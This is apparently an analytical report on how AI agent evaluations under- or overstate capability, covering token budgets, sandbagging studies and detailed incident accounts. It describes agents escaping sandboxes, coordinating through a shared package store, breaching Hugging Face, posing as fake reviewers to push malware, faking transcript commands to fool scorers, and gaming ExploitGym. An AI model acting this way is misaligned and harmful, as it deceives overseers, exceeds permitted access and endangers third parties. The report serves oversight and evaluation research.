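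A fixed limit affects long tasks most. AISI compared the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved a task, $T$, with the time $h$ that a skilled person would need. The relationship was roughly

$$T \propto h^{\beta}, \qquad 0.7 \le \beta \le 1$$

so a task twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. As the limit falls, the longest tasks drop out first, and they are the ones that determine a strong model's horizon. A human expert would need about 20 hours for AISI's range "The Last Ones", and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Repeating the test at 2.5 million would only have produced more failures.

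The token limit also affects forecasts. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend on a logarithmic scale is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the doubling time for horizons is about 63 per cent ($1/1.6$) as long. If users run their agents with large budgets, forecasts based on the capped results will therefore underestimate the agents' horizons by more each year.

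Long runs are not especially expensive. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's study with the testing company Irregular, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Agents solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

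Extra tokens improve scores much less on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the token budgets that testers usually allow with much larger ones, averaging the results over six models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
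| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small because testers already allow large budgets there. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where models hardly improved with over 600 times as many tokens. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where it gets weak feedback or none. The FrontierMath average comes from only twelve problems, and results varied widely between models.

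Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving. An evaluator who saw the older models level off at a million tokens might reasonably have kept that limit for the newer ones, and would then have missed part of their improvement.

### Repeated attempts

If an agent has probability $p$ of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts don't influence one another, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

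$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 2 per cent, this comes to 18 per cent for 10 attempts and 87 per cent for 100. The agent will therefore probably fail all ten attempts in a test but succeed at least once in a hundred attempts in use. If a single success is enough to cause harm, as with an escape from a sandbox, the safeguard has to withstand every attempt the agent makes in use. A company that runs thousands of agents can reach a hundred attempts at something without anyone deciding to try it.

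The formula gives too high an answer if $p$ is an average over tasks of different difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its average success rate were 50 per cent, the formula would predict that ten attempts at each task would solve 99.9 per cent of them. But if GPT-5 can't do the tasks it always failed, the true figure can't be much above two thirds.

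Agents that share discoveries break the independence assumption in the opposite direction. Suppose a task has two steps, and an agent that reaches either step has a 10 per cent chance of getting through it. An agent working alone completes both with probability $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1 per cent. Now let the agents work one after another, and let whoever solves the first step leave the solution where the others can read it. Later agents then need only the second step. If $q$ is the chance of getting through each step, the probability that the group has finished after $k$ attempts is

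$$1 - (1-q)^k(1 + kq)$$

Here $(1-q)^k$ is the chance that nobody has solved the first step, and $kq(1-q)^k$ is the chance that somebody has solved it but nobody has solved the second.

| Attempts | Chance of success working separately | Chance of success sharing the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 97% |

Agents working separately need 100 attempts on average, while agents that pool their work need 19. The advantage grows with the number of steps, since separate agents must complete every step in a single run. OpenAI's agents pooled their work during the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator who correctly measured the 1 per cent success rate but applied the standard formula to such a group would greatly underestimate what it could do. Sharing can also do harm, because if the first agent records a wrong conclusion, the rest may all follow it.

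Evaluators with a fixed token budget must choose between one long run and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by splitting the same number of tokens among ten runs and counting a task as solved if any run solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed agents from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving at a diminishing rate. Past a certain length, starting a fresh session improved results more than continuing the old one. The best split therefore depends on both the task and the model, and evaluators who try only one long run or only short runs may miss successes that the other approach would have produced.

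### What ten failures rule out

If an agent fails all $n$ attempts at a task, its success rate may still be well above zero. The usual way to find an upper limit is to ask how high the rate could be before a run of $n$ failures had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an agent fails all ten attempts at a task, we can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only success rates above about 26 per cent. An agent with a success rate just below that would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten more attempts.

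Many evaluations use fewer attempts than this. METR runs each task six times, and six failures exclude only success rates above 39 per cent, so some of the tasks that GPT-5 "always" failed may have been within its reach. McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts per task under each set of conditions, and five failures exclude only rates above 45 per cent. To avoid being misled by luck, they counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two attempts succeeded. An agent with a 20 per cent success rate would meet that standard in five attempts only about a quarter of the time.

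To exclude success rates above 2 per cent, a team must see an agent fail a task 149 times in a row. At AISI's average of 10 dollars per run, that costs about 1,500 dollars per task, or about 106,000 dollars for a suite of 71 tasks, the size of AISI's cyber set.

The calculation also assumes that each failure is separate evidence. If the harness cut off the instructions in all ten runs, the team has seen the same bug ten times and learned almost nothing about the agent. Results at one budget also may not carry over to another, as "The Last Ones" shows. But evaluators usually know more than the number of failures. If the agent also fails most of the easier tasks of the same kind, a success rate near 26 per cent is unlikely. Evaluators can also read the logs to see whether the agent nearly succeeded or never got started.

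### Tests without enough hard tasks

A time horizon comes from fitting a curve to an agent's successes and failures. If $h$ is the time a person needs for a task, the curve has the form

$$P(h) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h_{50} - \log_2 h)\big)$$

where $h_{50}$ is the horizon at 50 per cent success and $\beta$ is now the steepness of the curve. To locate $h_{50}$, evaluators need tasks that the agent sometimes fails. If it completes nearly everything, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 200 may fit the data about equally well.

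METR reached this limit in May 2026, when it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In January, METR (2026) had described a suite of 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

Small choices in the analysis have large effects because there are so few failures to fit. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, the 50 per cent horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, about a third of a doubling, while those of earlier models changed less (METR, 2026).

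AISI's longest standard cyber task takes a person 12 hours. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit lowers their success rates enough for AISI to fit the curve.

GPT-6 Astra also scored close to the maximum on a suite that measures how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its 50 per cent horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The suite developers' median forecasts were 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so even the bottom of the range is above their forecast for 2028. The range is wide because few tasks were hard enough to make Astra fail.

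Adding harder tasks solves the problem for a while. In November 2026, METR released an updated chart based on a new suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. But in METR's own report on its latest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still conclude that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

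### Later versions of the same model

A score describes the version evaluators tested, and developers often keep training a model after giving them a copy. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation. If horizons double every four months, two weeks of average progress adds only about an eighth of a doubling, which is too little to notice. But progress within a single model can be much more uneven, as with AISI's two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that uses the latest checkpoint internally may therefore be relying on test results for a weaker agent.

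### Models that recognise a test or hold back

The discussion so far assumes that the agent is trying to do well. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. They might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to avoid restrictions or retraining, or because a developer trained them to hide a dangerous skill. Believing that it is in a test doesn't always make a model more cautious. Mythos 5 kept attacking a real organisation after persuading itself that it was in a simulation.

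Researchers can easily get models to underperform on request. In an experiment described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), researchers measured each model's normal score on the multiple-choice test MMLU, then told it what accuracy to aim for and compared the results. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at lowering their scores as instructed. If that holds generally, the models that most need accurate testing are also the most able to distort their results.

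*Propensities Please* (2026) tested models on harmless questions, some with a note saying they were part of a dangerous-capability test. The researchers also trained the models on synthetic documents to reinforce that claim, and instructed them to score below the level that would get them judged dangerous. If a model scores lower with the note, the difference shows how far it is holding back. The method works only if the model answers honestly when the note is absent. On a real test of a dangerous skill, every question may look suspicious to the model, leaving evaluators with no honest score for comparison.

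*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) avoids that difficulty by building in the underperformance. One team trained five models, some to do badly under certain conditions and others as decoys, and a second team had to tell them apart. Unlike evaluators of a commercial model, the first team had a password that unlocked the hidden ability, so it could prove that a model was underperforming and wasn't simply weak.

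*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a check that clinicians use on patients who may be faking memory loss. Someone guessing on four-option questions will get about a quarter right, and will get 17 or fewer out of 100 only about 4 per cent of the time. A score that low therefore suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. When told to underperform, the small models in the study tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. The check doesn't detect this, and it would also miss a model that could score 80 per cent but aimed for 40, which is well above chance.

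The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. In these experiments people instructed or trained the models to hold back, so the results show that a large drop is possible but not how often one occurs without such intervention. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites earlier work in which some models strategically underperformed unprompted. A cautious evaluator might therefore widen the expected range, but there is no sound basis yet for adding a fixed number of points to every score.

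Further training can sometimes bring out a skill that a model is hiding, if people can supply examples of it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that this fails for abilities beyond any human's, because nobody can supply the examples.

### When scores overstate ability

Test scores can also be too high. AISI's cyber ranges have no active defenders and give the agent access at the start, so completing one is weaker evidence about attacks on a company that is watching for intruders. Extra attempts and feedback can also inflate scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit as many as 999 answers to a question. In half of the runs, they also told the models whether each answer was right, which a user who doesn't already know the answer can't do. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without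 it.

METR has several similar findings about its own measure. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and they do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software, partly because models perceive images poorly. That difference, five to seven doublings, is larger than any of the budget effects described above.

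The updated METR suite includes tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of task agents can complete with 80 per cent success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This evidence is important because it comes from real projects. But staff choose which tasks to give an agent, and if they choose harder ones as the models improve, the success rate can stay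 level while ability rises. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic.

It can be hard to tell whether measured time horizons are too long or too short. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, which would make horizons too long as well, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does such work every day. But METR averages only the successful human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failed ones raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings. The doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent in any version of the analysis, so evaluators can trust the trend more than any single horizon.

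New models can also do worse than their predecessors on some tasks. AISI found such drops on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite, even as average scores rose.

Overestimates and underestimates of an agent's abilities don't cancel out, because they tend to affect different kinds of work. An agent trying to get out of a sandbox can run a command, see whether it worked and try again. Larger budgets and repeated attempts help most in these conditions. Planning a research project provides little feedback of this kind, and agents tend to do worse at it than their benchmark scores suggest. Evidence that an agent writes poor research plans is therefore little reason to lower an estimate of its hacking skill.

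## How an overshoot is noticed

Evaluators usually find out that they underestimated an agent in one of four ways. A test score exceeds the forecast, a security system raises an alert, someone outside the organisation reports a problem, or a later search of transcripts reveals something nobody noticed at the time. A transcript records a single run, including the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their results. All four ways depend on records that people must start keeping before they know they will need them.

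### Scores above the forecast

To compare a score with the forecast, an evaluator needs a record of the model version, harness, token budget and number of attempts. The evaluator also needs the transcripts, because a high score can come from cheating.

Whether an overshoot is noticed depends heavily on the scoring rule. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI used the cybersecurity test ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a specified weakness. The agent must exploit that weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. METR investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without exploiting the specified weakness. They didn't simply submit the flags, because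 they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their transcripts. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have got a perfect score by submitting them.

OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. The expected success rate on an impossible task is zero, so even one success means that either the task was possible after all or the agent got the answer some other way. Evaluators could include a few impossible tasks on purpose to catch cheating, but such tasks also seem to have pushed OpenAI's agents into looking for ways around the test.

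Models may also have solved some tasks in unintended ways without anyone noticing. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, yet only 22 per cent of OpenAI's 898 tasks had gone unsolved. If the estimate is right and applies equally to OpenAI's tasks, models must have obtained about 70 flags or more by some unintended method, and the scorer counted them as successes. But the estimate may be too high. Checking would mean reading the transcripts of successful runs, which evaluators have less reason to do than for failures.

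A score on one of AISI's cyber ranges also wouldn't show that an agent had become better at deceiving people, unless the deception helped it complete the range.

### AISI's test of July 2026

AISI learned of its incident from a security alert. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that compared a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

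In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), but that rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left behind.

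That agent searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It then submitted malicious code to the project as a proposed change. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical report on what followed. The agent created a second account that posed as an independent reviewer, and it emailed malicious content to the project's maintainers. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used the second account to support the denial. A maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

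The agent had used Tor, an anonymity network, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged Tor traffic leaving a test machine. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines.

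The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so some of it went unseen for up to three days. AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. AISI allowed internet access, so an ordinary connection might not have set off the alert.

Staff can act on an alert like this only if network logs show which machine sent the traffic and a register links that machine to a run, model and set of instructions. Somebody also needs the authority to stop the run. AISI could do all this quickly, but the alert led staff to only one run. To find out what had happened in the others, they had to review the transcripts of all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading.

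AISI said the agents' activity was of "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It might have helped to require a new review of internet access before AISI tested any model stronger than those already approved for it.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters. His point about permission is fair, because the agents could reach GitHub without breaking through any barrier. In some runs, errors in the instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents broke the rules even in runs where they had everything they needed.

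The evidence of new competence is mixed. The agent used several invented identities to try to manipulate real people, behaviour AISI had never seen before, but a stranger spotted the malware and the attack failed. AISI can't say how far the agent understood that these people were real.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident involved far more agents, and the company took much longer to recognise it. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, most with little or no internet access. They could fetch software from an internal package store, which ran a program called Artifactory. Because they shared the store, they could leave files there for one another.

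According to OpenAI, an agent first left a file in the store on 20 April 2026. On 12 May an agent whose training task depended on a missing file left a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and within two weeks agents were using a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around 26 May one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using the message board and also saw some of the forbidden internet access.

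The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. The day before, agents had used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over the store. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.

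On 4 July the agents' traffic became so heavy that the store failed. The next day, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the store offline, replaced it, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

This was a quick and thorough repair of a software fault. But OpenAI then resumed testing agents on tasks, some of them impossible, with a shared package store still in place. Its incident responders had identified the message board more than a week earlier, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance.

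By 8 July, less than three days after the replacement store came into use, agents had set up a new message board in it. OpenAI notes that these agents had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. The missed warnings delayed a response, and in the meantime some agents earned rewards in training for getting around obstacles, which made the behaviour more common. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind its main research model, it found that serious unauthorised sharing between agents had risen sharply as training went on.

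### What the agents did together

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents divided up the work of finding a general way to cheat on ExploitGym. One agent coordinated several projects and handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of theirs. Agents with little budget left sometimes agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt at the task, so that the others could learn from the result. A lone agent could not have used this method, because it would have had no further attempt to apply what it learned to.

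METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. It added that this is hard to establish without more experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. Even so, each of OpenAI's sandboxes had to withstand an agent that could use the discoveries of hundreds of others.

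The attack grew out of the agents' search for clues about how ExploitGym scored their answers. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. The next day agents got into the company's production servers, and in under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not determine. The attack might otherwise have gone further. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability.

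Impossible tasks contributed a good deal to this. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved. Compared with the other 700 tasks, that makes an unsolved task

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. The large budgets that bring out an agent's full ability therefore also give it more opportunity to leave the test.

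### How OpenAI made the connection

The public first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which described tens of thousands of automated actions in a blog post on 16 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity connected with the package store. The activity came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and nothing at first suggested a link with Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of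 OpenAI's server and the same storage account. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs and disclosed the incident the next day.

The two companies could match their evidence because both had kept identifiers such as credentials, server names and account names. A victim's report is much less useful without such identifiers, because the laboratory has nothing to search for in its own logs. The victim also has to know whom to tell. The person who warned of malware during the AISI incident could not tell from the account, which had a false identity, that a government institute was running the agent.

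### Why the earlier warnings did not register

A security alert is hard to interpret when it comes from agents whose task is hacking. By Bayes' rule, the strength of an alert as evidence depends on how much more often it occurs when something is wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{alert})}{P(\text{fine} \mid \text{alert})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{fine})} \times \frac{P(\text{alert} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{alert} \mid \text{fine})}$$

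Suppose agents go out of bounds in 1 per cent of tests, and a network scan sets off an alert in 90 per cent of those. If ordinary hacking tests also set off the alert 60 per cent of the time, an alert raises the probability that an agent has gone out of bounds only from 1 to 1.5 per cent. If ordinary tests set it off just 1 per cent of the time, the probability rises to about 48 per cent. AISI's alert was the more informative kind, because its agents had little legitimate need for an anonymity network.

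OpenAI's responders investigated on 27 June and learned that the agents were communicating and using the store to move through the network. The run continued anyway, and a weak alert does not explain this, since staff had investigated. After the failure in July, other responders found the flaw in the store and repaired it. Each group dealt with the immediate problem, but nobody seems to have compared the team's observation in May, the scan in June and the failure in July, which together showed agents repeatedly getting past the limits of their sandboxes. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

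OpenAI has since expanded the automated monitoring of its agents' written reasoning. It says the system in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running in July. Staff would probably have had time to intervene, since about two and a half days passed between the first message on the new board and the first leak of data from Hugging Face's servers.

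OpenAI made this estimate itself, when it already knew what to look for, and METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards. The tools OpenAI already had in June raised an alert two weeks before the breach. An earlier alarm in July would have prevented the breach only if the staff who received it had stopped the run.

### How long each incident went unnoticed

The clearest comparison is between the start of an activity and the date when someone at the laboratory first recognised it.

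| Activity | Began | Someone at the laboratory recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's agents targeting real people | 25 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days |
| Message board at OpenAI | 12 May | About 26 May | About 2 weeks |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |

By this measure, OpenAI noticed the message board fairly early. The longer delay came afterwards, as OpenAI did not stop the tests until 55 days after the internal team's observation.

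The Claude models' breaches of three real organisations seem to have gone unnoticed for longer than any of these. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, and the tests went back to April. Staff may have discovered the breaches before announcing them, so the delay was at most three to four months. Anthropic's agents were supposed to have no internet access, so staff may have seen less reason to monitor their outgoing traffic. OpenAI also relied on restrictions that its agents had found ways around. AISI knew that its agents could reach the internet, and its delay was the shortest.

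### What a search of transcripts can establish

Once an alert or an outside report points to a problem, evaluators can review the transcripts to see how far it extended. In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR used about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. To check how complete the transcripts were, it chose 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had written each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts held just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

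Most of the transcripts had small gaps because the agents' working environments sometimes reset, which wiped the most recent part of the record. The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. METR reconstructed those times and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. It saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and the copy it received did not include the messages from the earlier board.

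Some agents had also falsified their own records. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), METR's collection of cases from before the attack, includes none in which an agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if people had used it.

In about 7 per cent of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation, an agent had faked actions so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. All the examples METR found were small, obvious experiments, and setting up the deception left traces in the transcript. The agents' reasoning showed that they were trying to fool the automated scorer. METR could not rule out subtler tampering that it had missed.

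OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both can be true only if the graders and monitors use different records from those METR received, or if the two organisations are describing different attempts. In either case, evaluators need at least one log that an agent cannot change from inside its sandbox.

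A search also depends on what counts as a match. METR's automated search found that at least 20 per cent of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some earlier searches, which used looser criteria and included other ways of interfering with the scorer, put the figure at around 50 per cent. METR knew that its search for faked actions had missed some, including those of the agent that founded the main message board. The 96 transcripts it did find are therefore a minimum. If evaluators check a sample by hand, they can correct such a count:

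$$\text{estimated cases} = \frac{\text{matches} \times \text{share of matches that are real}}{\text{share of real cases that the search finds}}$$

If 95 per cent of METR's 96 matches were real and the search found 80 per cent of all real cases, the corrected number would be $96 \times 0.95 / 0.8 = 114$.

METR's investigators had six days and far more text than they could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had sometimes been deliberately misleading. METR still thought it could not have done the work in six days without this help.

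OpenAI faced the same problem on a larger scale when it reviewed millions of past runs. It says it became better at finding this kind of behaviour once it knew what had happened. A laboratory that searches its records before any incident has no such example and is likely to find less.

### Evidence from ordinary use

These incidents all occurred in tests or training. Collections of reported incidents can help show whether agents in ordinary use also exceed what people thought they could do. By June 2026, METR had collected 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own evaluations, two from companies that wished to remain anonymous, and 24 from public documents. METR believes that most of the publicly documented cases happened in real use.

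Two larger collections draw on public reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of agent-related events disclosed since 2022. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure between people and agents.

An agent's action points to unexpected competence rather than excess permission if an agent of the expected ability, with the same access, could not have done it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack probably showed unexpected competence, because they discovered and combined flaws that the people running the systems did not know about.

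The best-known incidents from ordinary use did serious damage, but the capabilities involved should have been expected. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Anyone who gives a coding agent that kind of access should expect it to be able to delete a database or change a live system.

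Both papers open with examples of this sort. Wang and colleagues describe the Replit and Kiro incidents and a 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist. They say these cases differ in how much the system was allowed to do on its own, not in how capable it was. Kumar and colleagues also use the Replit case, and add researchers' demonstration that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, which required skill from the attacker rather than the agent. None of the four cases shows an agent with unexpected competence.

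These collections don't give a total for such cases because none of them classifies incidents that way. METR scores each case for overreach and deception. Wang and colleagues record the stage at which the interaction failed and how much autonomy the agent had. Kumar and colleagues record details such as the agent's role, its capabilities, how the event began and what happened to any safeguards, but not what the operator had expected the agent to be able to do. Even cases of excess permission are hard to count, because so few sources described the agent's access rights that Kumar and colleagues left that field out of their analysis.

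METR's overreach score comes closest to measuring competence, because within each severity level it reflects how hard the same action would have been for a person. But a task that is hard for people can still be well within what evaluators expect of an agent.

Most of the registry's 487 records are also about something other than overshoot. Of these records, 285 describe security weaknesses that people reported or demonstrated, only five of which led to real harm, and another 110 describe attacks or attempted attacks in the wild. The other 92 are failures in which nobody was trying to make the agent misbehave, so they are the natural place to look for an agent exceeding its expected abilities unprompted. Some of the attacks could also involve overshoot, if the attackers got an agent to do more than its developer had thought possible.

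The selection criteria for these collections make overshoot harder to find. Wang and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm, and METR includes only cases in which an agent acted against its user's intentions. If an agent finished a week's work overnight when its employer had expected it to fail, that would be a clear overshoot, but neither collection would include it. It would probably not reach the registry either, since people seldom report a success as an incident.

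The collections are incomplete even for the failures they are meant to cover. When Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they would have missed about 230 in total. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to estimate how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident.

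To identify overshoots in ordinary use, companies would need written forecasts, transcripts and a record of each agent's permissions. Without these, someone investigating an incident can often establish that the agent had too much access, but has little basis for judging whether its skill should have been a surprise.

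## Reproducing an overshoot and ruling out other explanations

Evaluators need to rule out more ordinary explanations before concluding that a surprising success shows capability overshoot. The agent may have seen the answer in training or exploited a flaw in the scoring. The task or the agent's access may have differed from what the evaluators intended. The agent may also have already had the skill without using it, or succeeded by luck. Several of these explanations can be true at once, so evaluators need to test each one with a check whose result would be different if the agent had become more capable.

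| Other explanation | Check | Result that favours greater competence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Set new tasks of similar difficulty, written after the model's training data ends | The agent does about as well on the new tasks |
| Scoring error | Read the transcript and confirm the result by a second method | The agent did the work that the score stands for |
| Misconfigured task | Compare the task the agent received with the intended one, repair it and rerun | The agent still succeeds |
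| Excess permissions | Give an agent of the expected ability the same access and tell it to try | The other agent tries and fails |
| Changed propensity | Tell an earlier model, with permission, to do the same thing | The earlier model tries and fails |
| Chance | Run fresh attempts and leave out the surprising one | Successes recur more often than forecast |

### Rival explanations

A model can solve a task from memory if its training data included the solution. OpenAI worried that this could affect an exploit-writing benchmark, so it built another from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that V8's maintainers did not yet know about. Those two are the best evidence against memorisation, because no published solution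 existed. The other results are weaker evidence, because a recent flaw rules out memorisation only if it was disclosed after the model's training data ended.

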